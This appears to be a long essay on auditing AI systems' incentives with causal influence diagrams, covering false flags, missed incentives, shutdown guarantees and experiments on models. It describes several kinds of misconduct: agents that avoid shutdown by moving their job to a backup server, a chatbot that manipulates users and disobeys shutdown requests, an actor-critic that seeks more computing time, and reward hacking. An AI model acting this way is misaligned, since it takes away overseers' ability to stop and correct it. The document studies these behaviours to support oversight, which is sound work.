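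An auditor relying on the reduced game would conclude that the robot doesn't use what it knows about the food, although in that outcome it does. The same mistake could cause an auditor to miss two pricing agents coordinating through a public signal unrelated to their costs. Milch and Koller's method is a good way to find an equilibrium quickly, but it can't justify dismissing a flag, because the deleted observations may matter in the equilibria it loses.

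### Calculating the incentive from a full model

An auditor who knows all the functions and probabilities can calculate the incentive directly. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source Python library that does both kinds of analysis. It can run the four incentive tests from the graph alone, provided the graph has a single decision. If the functions and probabilities are also supplied, it finds the optimal policy and its expected reward, and calculates the value of an observation. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* also lists a function that calculates the value of control.

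Two models from the PyCID paper show what the calculation adds. In both, a system sees an applicant's information, coded as 0 or 1, and predicts a grade. In the first model, the two values are equally likely and the system earns 1 when its prediction matches the information. It earns 1 by copying what it sees and would average 0.5 without seeing it, so the observation is worth 0.5. In the second, the score equals the prediction with probability 0.7, whatever the applicant's information. The system should always predict 1, which earns 0.7 on average with or without the observation, so the observation is worth nothing. Both models fit the same graph, and the graph test flags the observation in each.

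Direct calculation can also remove flags that no record of contexts could remove, such as the one in the undercutting market, where a low price is always best. Because it measures the size of an incentive, it also helps an auditor who can carry out only a few investigations choose which flags to pursue.

The main difficulty is finding the numbers, and the graph can help. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extends s-reachability from decisions to every variable. The resulting test, r-reachability, identifies the variables whose probabilities or payoffs could change the best rule at a given decision. For the hiring system, it flags the mix of temperaments among applicants, the applicants' rule and the firm's payoffs, but not the applicants' payoffs. An auditor who has measured how applicants behave therefore doesn't need to find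 out how much university costs them. The test is sound, so the auditor can safely leave out any variable it doesn't flag.

The calculations can also take a lot of computing time. Poole and Zhang point out that even approximating probabilities in a network is hard in the worst case, although their algorithm uses contexts to reduce the work. With several agents, the game tree that Hammond and colleagues have to solve grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observations. They limit its size by using the graph to split the game into parts solved one after another, so clears from the screen also shorten the later calculation.

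Even when all the numbers are known, an incentive calculation may have more than one answer. Hammond and colleagues describe two governments whose security algorithms each decide whether to attack the other's agency. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, because in each case neither side gains by changing its decision alone. An auditor who calculated only the peaceful equilibrium would conclude that the algorithms have no reason to attack. But if each side might occasionally attack by mistake, mutual attack remains an equilibrium and peace does not. A sound calculation would therefore have to cover every equilibrium the agents could plausibly reach.

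### How long a precise result lasts

The main objection to more precise tests is that their results may no longer hold after the next round of training, as the constructed recommender example showed. When the graph alone rules out an incentive, that result holds however the numbers change.

This is a good reason not to replace the graph with a calculation, but a weaker reason not to run one afterwards. The variables the screen clears don't depend on the calculation, so wrong numbers can cause errors only among the flagged variables, which could never be durably cleared anyway. Without the calculation, the auditor would have to reject the feature, leave the flag unresolved, or let a reviewer dismiss it. A reviewer's judgement also depends on assumptions about numbers and contexts, and a calculation at least makes them explicit.

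The auditor can also work out how far the numbers would have to move before the flag became true. Take the hiring firm again, with its payoffs of 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and −1 for turning a hard worker away. If a share p of some group is hard-working, hiring a member of that group earns 5p − 2 on average and rejecting one earns −p, so hiring is better whenever p is above 1/3. Suppose that 60% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates are hard workers. The system should then hire everyone, and seeing the degree has no value, although the graph test flags it. The result depends on the figure for non-graduates:

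| Hard workers among non-graduates | Hire | Reject | Best choice | Value in seeing the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.25 | −0.45 | hire | no |
| 35% | −0.25 | −0.35 | hire | no |
| 30% | −0.50 | −0.30 | reject | yes |

If the auditor's survey could be off by up to 10 percentage points, the true share of hard workers among non-graduates is between 35% and 55%. Hiring is best throughout that range, so the auditor can set the flag aside without knowing the exact share. If the survey could be off by up to 15 points, the range would extend down to 30%, where hiring is no longer best, and the flag would have to stay. Calculating with ranges is an over-approximation, like the program checker's, and is sound as long as the true values stay inside them. But the true values may move outside the ranges. For example, a new scholarship that drew hard-working people into university could push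 the share among non-graduates below a third without any change at the firm.

Such a margin exists only for incentives that depend on which choice is best, such as value of information and strategic reliance. For an instrumental control incentive, any effect on the reward counts, and an estimate with any error can show that the effect is small but normally can't show that it is zero. To clear such a flag outright, an auditor must show that an arrow is vacuous, for example because nobody reads the oracle's answers in reward mode. That result would still hold after retraining or a change in the odds of the coin toss, but it would fail as soon as somebody read an answer in reward mode.

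## When graph tests miss harmful incentives or give false comfort

Even an auditor who tolerates false flags, or checks them with a finer test, stops examining the variables that the graph test clears. The theorems justify this only if the diagram is right, and only for incentives as the papers define them. But an arrow can be missing, another part of the system can adapt in ways the arrows don't show, or training can produce a system that pursues something its reward never favoured. And when designers want an incentive, such as one to respond to a shutdown command, a false flag is dangerous because it can lead the auditor to believe that the system has the incentive when it doesn't.

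### A missing arrow

Suppose the company behind the constructed recommender calculates the reward entirely from its click model, which predicts 0.36 clicks for a calm post and 0.33 for a polarising one. An auditor draws the diagram from the design document, which lists the post and the user's original profile as the model's only inputs. In that diagram, no path runs from the posts through the user's influenced opinion to the reward, so the test finds no incentive to influence that opinion.

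Since then, however, an engineer has given the click model one more input, the time the user spends reading replies. Only heated users read them at length, and the model adds 0.10 to its prediction for users who do. As before, a calm post leaves the user heated with probability 0.1 and a polarising post with probability 0.6. The expected rewards become:

- calm post: 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.37
- polarising post: 0.33 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.39

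Polarising posts are now optimal, but only because of their effect on opinion. They would earn 0.34 if they polarised users no more than calm posts do. The test applied its rule correctly, but the diagram omits the path from opinion through reading time to the reward. The auditor therefore gets the same result as for a safe system, with no flag to investigate.

With the path test, drawing every doubtful arrow protects against missed incentives but produces more flags. With the value of information test, doing so can wrongly clear a variable, because an arrow into the decision means that the system sees something. In the grade predictor, the test clears race only because the diagram shows the system seeing the applicant's high school. If the school field is blank in the live data, that result is wrong. An auditor who is unsure whether the system sees a variable should run the test with and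 without the arrow, and accept a clearance only if both runs produce it.

### Who draws the diagram

A system's design determines what goes into its reward but not how users react to posts, and logs of past behaviour may not settle that either. Carey gives a small example. A decision D is 0 or 1, and a variable W always copies it. The reward could be W + D or 2D. Both versions produce identical data under every policy, but the decision affects the reward through W only in the W + D version. Likewise, if polarising posts always made users heated, click logs could never show whether that reaction or the post itself caused the clicks. Somebody would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

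Language models can now draw causal influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a model the instructions for a task and a list of available actions, and had it build a diagram one node and one arrow at a time with the PyCID library. They then put a text version of the diagram into the prompt of the agent doing the task. The agent could revise the diagram after each step.

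An automatic check can detect structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts, but not whether an arrow is missing or false. For example, a coding agent may have to decide whether to run a script, where both the script and the decision affect safety. If the model omits the arrow from the decision to safety, the diagram still has no loops and everything is still connected through the script. The diagram passes the check, yet a path test on it would indicate that running the script can't affect safety. Hahm and colleagues found that their agents refused harmful tasks more often with the diagrams. This is good evidence that the diagrams are useful as prompts, but it doesn't show that the arrows were right.

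*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to finding causal graphs in general. It recommends that established algorithms find the graph, while language models help people understand their data, choose a method and interpret the output. Causal claims then rest on stated assumptions, statistical checks and decisions that a user has approved. An audit also benefits because the system being audited doesn't supply the diagram used to judge it.

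Program analysts have long debated the same weakness. Many of their tools use a call graph, which shows which functions in a program can call which others. But a Java program can use reflection to choose which function to call while it is running, for example by reading a name from a text file. A tool that reads only the program's code may miss that call and any errors in the code it reaches. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) reports that most static analysis tools handle reflection only partially or ignore it. Smaragdakis (2016) said in an invited talk that an analysis that is sound for a restricted model of a language is typically not sound for the full language.

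The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) describes unsoundness as ubiquitous among practical tools that analyse whole programs, and says that most researchers outside a small group of experts don't realise this. It calls such tools "soundy", meaning roughly that they are sound except for certain features they can't yet handle. This is reasonable if users know the exceptions, but often they don't. *Systematic Mutation-based Evaluation of the Soundness of Security-focused Android Static Analysis Techniques* (2021) found that papers and manuals leave many unsound assumptions unstated. Developers may not know about an assumption themselves, perhaps because they inherited it from earlier research. Researchers are still trying to trace the gaps to their causes, as in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026), which concerns call graphs.

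An auditor who copies a recommender diagram from a published paper can repeat its omissions in the same way. One remedy is to list the arrows left out on judgement and report which findings of no incentive would no longer hold if each were added. The reflection paper describes a similar approach for programs, in which a tool called SOLAR identifies the reflective calls it has resolved unsoundly or imprecisely.

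Defenders of graph tests can fairly reply that none of this undermines the theorems. Any method that relies on a model fails when the model is wrong, and a full calculation based on the design document would have missed the reading-time input too. Everitt has also said, in a comment under a forum post by zac_kenton, that work with influence diagrams is valuable primarily for conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist for inferring causes is almost irrelevant. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it is less help to an auditor, who has to vouch for a particular diagram.

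### Parts of the system that adapt

A diagram can have all its arrows and still mislead. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) re-examine the predicted-clicks redesign, which passes the path test and was proposed by Everitt and colleagues (Everitt is an author of both papers). They point out that developers commonly train click models on data from past users. Those users had already reacted to the posts they saw, so the model's predictions include the effect of posts on opinion.

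In the constructed recommender, a model trained on real clicks would predict 0.34 clicks for a calm post and 0.49 for a polarising one, so the recommender would show polarising posts. If polarising posts had made users' opinions no more heated than calm posts do, they would have averaged 0.29 clicks in the training data, and the recommender would show calm posts. Its choice therefore depends on how posts change opinions. Yet for any individual user, the predicted clicks are fixed once the recommender has picked the post, and later changes in that user's opinion don't affect them. The graph test's all-clear is therefore correct by definition, with no arrow missing between the ordinary variables, even though the recommender polarises its users.

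Kenton and colleagues show the dependence by adding a second node for each variable to represent its mechanism, the rule by which the variable responds to its parents. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule would change the second once every part of the system had time to relearn. Here a chain of such arrows runs from the rule for opinions to the rule for predicted clicks, and then to the recommender's policy. In their account, an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By that standard, the recommender influences opinion in a goal-directed way.

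The same thing happens in the actor-critic, a common design for learning systems. An actor chooses actions, and a critic scores each possible action. The actor's reward is the score of the action it picks, while the critic's reward depends on how closely its scores match the reward that follows. Suppose one action gets the system more computing time and leads to a reward of 5, and the other leads to a reward of 3. The critic learns to score them 5 and 3, so the actor picks the action that brings more computing time. If the consequences were swapped, the scores would swap and the actor would change its choice.

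The actor therefore behaves as if it were trying to control how much computing time the system has. But the only path from its action to its own reward goes straight to the score, so the single-agent test finds no incentive to control computing time. In a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the actor-critic design as their example of how interaction between agents can produce this behaviour without the formal incentive.

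Carey gives an example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which the result depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the agent. The example uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the path test flags the future state of the learner's environment. If the analyst treats only the step that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state counts as a side effect and the test does not flag it. The physical system is the same in both cases, and Carey notes that its influence on the future state may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

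Carey's broader concept of an impact incentive would catch this. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a set amount from where some baseline policy would leave it. The graph test for impact incentives flags a variable whenever the decision can affect both it and some reward, even if no path connects the two. It flags the future state in both drawings of the Q-learner and opinion in the redesigned recommender, but it also flags every other variable the decision can reach in those diagrams, however harmless.

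Even this test can miss an incentive if another agent learns from experience. The following product-review example uses a structure described by Kenton and colleagues. One AI system writes reviews, and another buys advertising for a manufacturer. The reviewer's reward is 1 when the buyer places an advertisement. The buyer gains 2 from advertising alongside a favourable review and loses 1 alongside an unfavourable one, but has to order before the review appears. In the diagram, arrows run from the review to the buyer's profit, and from the order to both the buyer's profit and the reviewer's reward. No path leads from the review to the reviewer's reward, so neither test flags anything for the reviewer.

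Over several months, though, the buyer learns how often the reviews are favourable, and advertising pays if the share is above a third. A reviewer that is favourable 20% of the time earns nothing, while one that is favourable 40% of the time earns 1 on every product. Training that compares policies over those months will prefer the lenient reviewer. Kenton and colleagues rule out such strategies by assumption and leave the question of which agents learn them to future work. The s-reachability test gives some warning because it flags the buyer's decision as relying on the reviewer's, but an auditor who checked only the reviewer's incentives would miss it.

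Kenton and colleagues conclude that graph analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism except those of the decisions has an incoming arrow, meaning that only the agents' own policies may be tuned to how something else behaves. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a narrower condition, that the single-decision tests are usable when no other mechanism adapts to the particular change under consideration. An auditor can check this by asking, for each component, whether it would have come out differently if users or other agents had responded differently. Click models trained in the usual way fail this check, and freezing them afterwards doesn't help, because they have already learned from users whose opinions the posts had changed.

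Defenders of the tests can again reply that the analyst chose the wrong model. Kenton and colleagues show that a coarser diagram of the actor-critic, which treats the pair as one agent, gives the expected flags on the state and the reward. An auditor of a system like this should probably begin with the coarse diagram. But the wrong diagram also looked reasonable, and the analyst cannot tell from an ordinary diagram that a finer or coarser one would give a different answer. Carey accepts that the approach in *Discovering Agents* still depends on which variables the analyst counts as mechanisms, and calls for more research on this.

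### Trained systems that are not optimal

The incentive definitions concern optimal policies, and training doesn't always produce one. Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained system can go wrong in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. In reward hacking, the system exploits a badly specified reward to score well without doing the intended task. In misgeneralisation, the feedback may have been correct, but the system extends it to new situations in an unintended way. Graph tests are good at finding openings for reward hacking because they follow the paths by which a system can earn reward. They can't detect misgeneralisation, which need not involve any such path.

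The recommender can show polarising posts even when the diagram is complete, no other component adapts, and the test correctly finds that it has nothing to gain by changing opinions. Suppose its click model ignores influenced opinion and its training data came mostly from sport, where the posts with the highest predicted clicks happened to be those with the angriest replies. Choosing posts by predicted clicks and choosing them by angry replies earned the same reward there, so the recommender could have learned either rule. On political posts, the two rules select different posts. If the recommender learned to choose by angry replies, it now shows polarising posts, even though calm ones would earn it more reward.

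A system can also act on an incentive that no longer exists. Carey defines intent using a model of what the agent believes, which may differ from its actual situation. A recommender that first learned from real clicks may keep acting as if they counted after the company has removed them from the reward. To catch this, the auditor would need a diagram of the recommender's beliefs. Carey doubts that auditors can generally get one, because current systems don't always have a causal model of their environment, and their knowledge is spread over thousands or millions of weights that are hard to interpret.

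The 2025 experiments with language-model diagrams also give some evidence of the gap between trained and optimal behaviour. One benchmark that Hahm and colleagues used has 4,050 cases in which an agent is asked to run or write harmful code. They compared a prompt telling the agent to put safety first with their own prompt, which included the diagram.

| Model | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, diagram prompt |
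|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% |

The models' weights and past training were the same under both prompts. The models had also drawn the diagrams themselves from the task instructions, so an optimal agent would have learned almost nothing from them, but these agents' refusal rates rose by up to 22 percentage points. The two prompts also differed in wording, and newer models have long surpassed these 2024 ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, such behaviour would be hard to predict from the reward alone. Research on the wider problem continues, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys reward hacking together with emergent misalignment, in which models develop broader bad behaviour that nobody directly trained for.

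With several agents, there may be no stable optimum for training to reach. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) describe a coin-matching game between Alice and Bob. Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, after forgetting what he submitted. He forfeits if the two moves differ. If he always plays heads, Alice can exploit that, and if he randomises separately each time, he may contradict himself and lose. They prove that the game has no equilibrium when players randomise independently at each decision, but has one if Bob can randomise once at the start and commit to the result. An auditor who wants to predict equilibrium behaviour from a diagram therefore needs to know whether the agents can commit in this way.

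Everitt, Fox and colleagues, who use these tests, describe incentives as some of the key forces on behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface with the environment. So an auditor may be correct that a recommender has no incentive to change opinions, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that the recommender won't try to change them. More training on the same reward should narrow this gap between incentives and behaviour in the situations that training covers, but it gives much less assurance about other situations.

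### When designers want the incentive

Over-reporting a harmful incentive wastes time and money, but a failure can go unnoticed if the over-reported incentive is one the auditor wants. For example, a system that should stop on command needs a response incentive on the command. An auditor may be pleased when the test flags one, but the flag shows only that some model compatible with the graph has the incentive, and the audited system may not.

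Suppose an AI agent earns 10 for finishing a job and 0 for stopping. If it continues after a stop command, it pays a penalty. In some designs it can also move the job to a backup server, which costs 3 but lets it escape the penalty. The agent sees the command, and both the command and its decision affect the reward, so the arrows are the same in every design. Without a command, the agent always does best by continuing. After a stop command, its options are worth:

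| Design | Continue | Stop | Move to backup | Best choice | Response incentive | Graph test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 6, no backup | 4 | 0 | – | continue | no | flag |
| Penalty 12, no backup | −2 | 0 | – | stop | yes | flag |
| Penalty 12, backup | −2 | 0 | 7 | move | yes | flag |

With a penalty of 6, the flag is an over-report and the agent ignores the command. With a penalty of 12 and a backup server, the flag is true because the command changes the agent's behavior, but in the wrong direction. Only the design in the middle row does what the operators want. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that graph analysis can show whether an agent has an incentive to respond, but not whether it will respond appropriately.

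The same caution applies to the penalty meant to discourage a recommender from letting its users drift towards extremism. The test would flag opinion even if the penalty were far too small to change the recommender's behaviour.

### What a shutdown guarantee requires

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what would have to be true of a system before a human could rely on shutting it down. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users benefit from the conversation and half are harmed by it. If the chatbot keeps running, it is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to a user who is harmed, and if it shuts down it is worth 0 to either. Left alone, users ask it to shut down exactly when it harms them. But the chatbot can manipulate them, which reverses their requests, and it can then obey or disobey. Their equations give these results for four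 policies:

| Policy | User who benefits | User who is harmed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Don't manipulate, never shut down | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulate, obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the worst of the four policies, the chatbot always obeys users, but the users who should ask it to shut down don't. The policy that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they request does as well on average as the honest one, because the two reversals cancel out. However, it takes control away from users. If they came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would be worth −1 to them, compared with 0 for a chatbot that shut down.

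Carey and Everitt therefore require three things:

- **Obedience.** The system certainly shuts down if someone tells it to, including any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** The human certainly asks for shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the system continue would be worse than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

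Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the system does not harm the human on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

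No graph test can establish any of the three, because they depend on probabilities and on how much the human gains or loses. Even a favourable pair of results from the graph isn't enough. One proposed method, utility indifference, gives the system a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown instruction, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing one. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the instruction. But Carey and Everitt explain that such a system may still create other agents that keep running, and has no reason to keep the human properly informed. An auditor could therefore find no incentive to control the instruction, and see an incentive to respond to it flagged, even though agents the system created would keep running after shutdown.

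Their conditions are hard to meet in practice. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the human. Designers who knew exactly what that was could build it into the reward and would have much less need for a shutdown command. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and penalties for large or irreversible effects, but they expect that some existing methods will not guarantee vigilance.

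Here too the test correctly determines whether the arrows allow a response to the command, but the operators want to know whether the system will stop. When designers want an incentive, the informative result is that the test rules it out. If no information about the command reaches the decision, or if the command makes no difference to any reward the agent can affect, the test rules out a response incentive, and the designers know that at least one optimal policy ignores the command. They can then reject or repair the design before anyone has measured a penalty.

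## What evidence should be required before setting a flagged incentive aside

An auditor who sets a flag aside may be making any of three claims. The first is that the incentive is absent, because the system's decision doesn't affect its reward through the flagged variable. The second is that the incentive exists but is too weak to change which choice is best. The third is that it does change the best choice, but the trained system doesn't act on it.

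The constructed recommender illustrates all three. If its reward never uses real clicks, there is no incentive on the user's opinion. If the reward uses real clicks 10% of the time, the incentive exists, but calm posts still earn more reward than polarising ones. At 30%, polarising posts earn more, so the auditor could set the flag aside only by claiming that the trained recommender shows calm posts anyway.

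If a report records only "false positive", the reader can't tell which claim the auditor made, and the claims can stop being true for different reasons. A new path can create an incentive that was absent. A weak incentive can become decisive when a number changes. The claim about the trained system can become false whenever the developers retrain the system.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two thought experiments that help separate absent incentives from weak ones. In one, the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the flagged variable and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the reward, the incentive exists. The other experiment, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, tests whether the agent would choose differently if its decision had no influence on the variable.

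Both lead to the same graph test, but they can give different answers once the auditor has numbers. When real clicks count 10% of the time, there is an incentive on opinion under the first but not the second, because calm posts are best with or without the influence. When they count 30% of the time, there is an incentive under both, because the recommender would switch to calm posts if it lost its influence.

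### Showing that an arrow is missing or idle

To show that an instrumental control incentive is absent, the auditor has to rule out every path from the decision through the flagged variable to the reward. Where a path runs through software, the auditor can trace it by listing every input to the code that computes the reward, then the inputs to those inputs, and so on back to the decision. The auditor has to trace the running system, not the design document. In the earlier example, this trace would have found the reading-time input that an engineer added to the click model.

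The auditor can also give the reward code the same post and profile with different reading times. If the reward changes, the arrow exists, but a thousand attempts without a change don't rule it out, because the code might use reading time only for some users. This test is therefore a useful check on the trace but can't replace it.

An auditor who needs to prove that a causal path is broken should look for a missing arrow in the software, because nobody can trace an arrow that runs through people, and measuring users can show only that its effect is small. The company may be able to show that users' opinions never affect the reward, even though it can't rule out that posts affect those opinions.

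Evidence that one arrow is missing from the graph can justify setting aside many flags at once. Muske and Serebrenik's *Survey of Approaches for Handling Static Analysis Alarms* reviews 79 studies of how to deal with warnings about code. Some methods group alarms so that if the leading alarm in a group is false, the others must be false. The same reasoning applies to incentive flags when 40 variables form a single chain from the decision to the reward, because one missing arrow breaks the chain and removes all 40 flags. It doesn't apply when variables are grouped because they look alike. Muske and Serebrenik also warn that discarding alarms because a classifier predicts nobody will act on them can hide real errors.

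Often the arrow exists but has no effect in the current context, as when the share of real clicks is zero. The auditor then needs evidence that the context won't change. A configuration file with the share set to zero shows only the current setting. Code that blocks training at any other value is better evidence, and reward code that can't accept real clicks is better still.

The auditor should try to defeat the enforcement, for example by setting the share to 10% in a test copy and confirming that training stops. The auditor should also check for other routes, such as a fallback that uses real clicks whenever the frozen click model is offline. The system must also have no way to influence the context.

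Enforcement has to apply during training, because a recommender that has learned from real clicks may keep its habits after the company blocks them.

A good trace and tested enforcement together rule out the incentive, however strong the other arrows in the graph are. They don't rule out harmful side effects, habits that generalise badly from training, or influence through a click model that learned from users whose opinions earlier posts had changed.

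### Calculating over the whole plausible range

If the arrow does carry influence, the auditor may still be able to show that the incentive is too weak to matter. A calculation from best estimates isn't enough, because several estimates can be wrong at once. For the recommender, the lead of polarising posts over calm ones is

q × (h × c − d) − (1 − q) × g

where q is the share of real clicks, h is the extra chance that a polarising post heats the user, c is the extra real clicks from a heated user, d is the direct loss of real clicks from a polarising post, and g is the calm post's lead in the frozen click model. With q at 0.1 and everything else at its best estimate, the result is −0.012, so calm posts are best. Suppose that the auditor attaches these ranges to the other four quantities:

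| Quantity | Best estimate | Plausible range | Lead of polarising posts if only this is at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of heating (h) | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.008 |
| Extra clicks when heated (c) | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | −0.007 |
| Direct loss of clicks (d) | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | −0.010 |
| Calm post's lead in the click model (g) | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 | −0.003 |

Changing one quantity at a time never makes polarising posts the best choice, but setting all four to their worst values gives those posts a lead of 0.1 × 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.02 = +0.009. The flag therefore has to stay, even though every row of the table looks reassuring.

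The auditor could ask for better measurements or a lower q. At the best estimates, calm posts remain best while q is below 1/6 (about 16.7%), but in the worst case q must be below about 6.9%. If the company enforced a 5% limit on q, calm posts would lead by at least 0.0055 anywhere in the ranges.

The worst case is easy to find here because increasing each quantity changes the result in only one direction, which puts the worst case at the ends of the ranges. In a model where increasing a quantity first helps and then hurts, checking only the ends could miss the worst case, and the auditor would need a proof or a careful search.

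*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) proposes a similar check for policies that offer people personalised incentives to make sustainable choices. People might manipulate such a policy to get larger incentives, so a regulator would use their observed choices to estimate how they behave, then compare the gain from manipulation with its cost using both mathematical bounds and simulations. The bounds matter because a simulation covers only the kinds of people its designers included. The regulator would deploy the policy only if the gain never exceeded the cost during the relevant period. In a London case study, the cost exceeded the gain.

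All of these calculations assume that the system makes the choice that earns it the most reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this assumption with a game in which an agent can earn a private reward or pay a fee to discover a hidden danger facing another agent. Paying always helps the team, but it benefits the agent only if its share of the team's reward exceeds 0.35 plus the fee, or 0.45 when the fee is 0.10.

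OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold closely. It never paid when paying meant a net loss of 0.05, paid 68.9% of the time at break-even, and always paid when paying meant a net gain of 0.05. For a model like this, a small error in the auditor's numbers could reverse the predicted behaviour, which is a good reason to require a margin.

Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where it lost by doing so, even though it correctly identified the option with the higher payoff. In its visible reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. That behaviour is welcome, but an auditor who predicted from the payoffs that Fable 5 wouldn't pay would have been wrong almost every time. The payoffs came from a prompt, so the result shows how models respond to incentives they read about, which may differ from how training on a reward shapes them.

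### Experiments that alter the path

The claim that a trained system doesn't act on an incentive requires evidence from that system. The system's own explanations of its choices are not enough. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that some factors that substantially changed models' decisions didn't appear in their explanations. An auditor can learn more by cutting or altering the flagged path and checking whether the decisions change.

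The alteration has to reach whatever produces the decisions. If engineers cut the path from opinion to reward after training, a recommender with fixed weights will choose the same posts as before, so the result can't show why it learned to choose them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proves a version of this point, that an incentive which never enters an agent's decision can't affect its behaviour.

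For the recommender, a proper experiment would train two copies from the same starting point, one with the path and one without, and compare their choices for the same users. The auditor would need several such pairs, because two training runs can differ by chance.

Experiments on language models are quicker because a researcher can change what the model reads, but changing the words may not change the incentive. In 240 runs with two models, Su found that wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but probably because it increased their ability, not because they responded to an incentive.

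*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found a related difference between two of its test settings. In a bargaining game that subtracted a penalty from the score of any agent that misstated how much it valued the goods, the size of the penalty affected lying more than the instructions or the difficulty of the task did. In a village game that only restated the incentive in words, the instructions mattered about three times as much as the incentive. An auditor therefore shouldn't set aside a flag about a reward just because a sentence describing the reward had no effect.

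These experiments also need controls. In *Resist and Update* (2026), pressure that should have been irrelevant changed 77% of one small Qwen model's answers and 91% of another's. Matched changes to the prompt's style or the asker's prestige changed none. This is good evidence that the models responded to the pressure and not just to different wording.

Without a control like this, even a real change in behaviour is hard to interpret. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number systematically changed what models did, even though this does not change the incentives.

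Average behaviour can be misleading too. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models offers to accept or reject and varied what they would get for rejecting. Only one model set its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs implied it should. Another accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. An auditor who saw only its acceptance rate might have inferred a preference, when the model wasn't responding to the payoffs.

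An experiment on the path can also show that a good result came about in an unexpected way. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of agents paying to discover the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training games, the dangerous option was always the one with the highest visible value, and the new prompts relied on this pattern. With the same prompts, success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, and to zero when Malenfant reversed it.

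Even a careful experiment can only bound the size of an effect. Suppose two recommenders, trained with and without the path, each make 3,000 independent choices and each show polarising posts 20% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus two percentage points. A real difference of two points would mean 20,000 extra polarising posts per million choices.

### When the training method reveals an incentive

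In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. A recommender, for example, can improve its results by making better predictions or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way.

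The third claim therefore covers two cases. A system may fail to act on an incentive because its training method hides the incentive from it, or because the system is still too weak or too briefly trained to exploit it. Only a hidden incentive would stay unexploited with more training, and the two cases are hard to tell apart by watching a large system.

Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny tests in which they could be confident that a learner would pursue any revealed incentive. One is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next turn by 1. The researchers set the agent to care only about its current reward, so it should defect every time.

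Agents trained in the ordinary way did defect. Agents trained with population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often cooperated, especially in large populations, even though each agent's reward still covered only the current turn. A learner's past cooperation improved its current environment, so cooperative learners scored better and the selection step kept them.

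The incentive can also show up without an added selection step. Q-learning had none and still settled at 80% to 90% cooperation in three of five runs. An auditor who tested only one of the other two runs would have seen the agent stop cooperating and might have cleared it.

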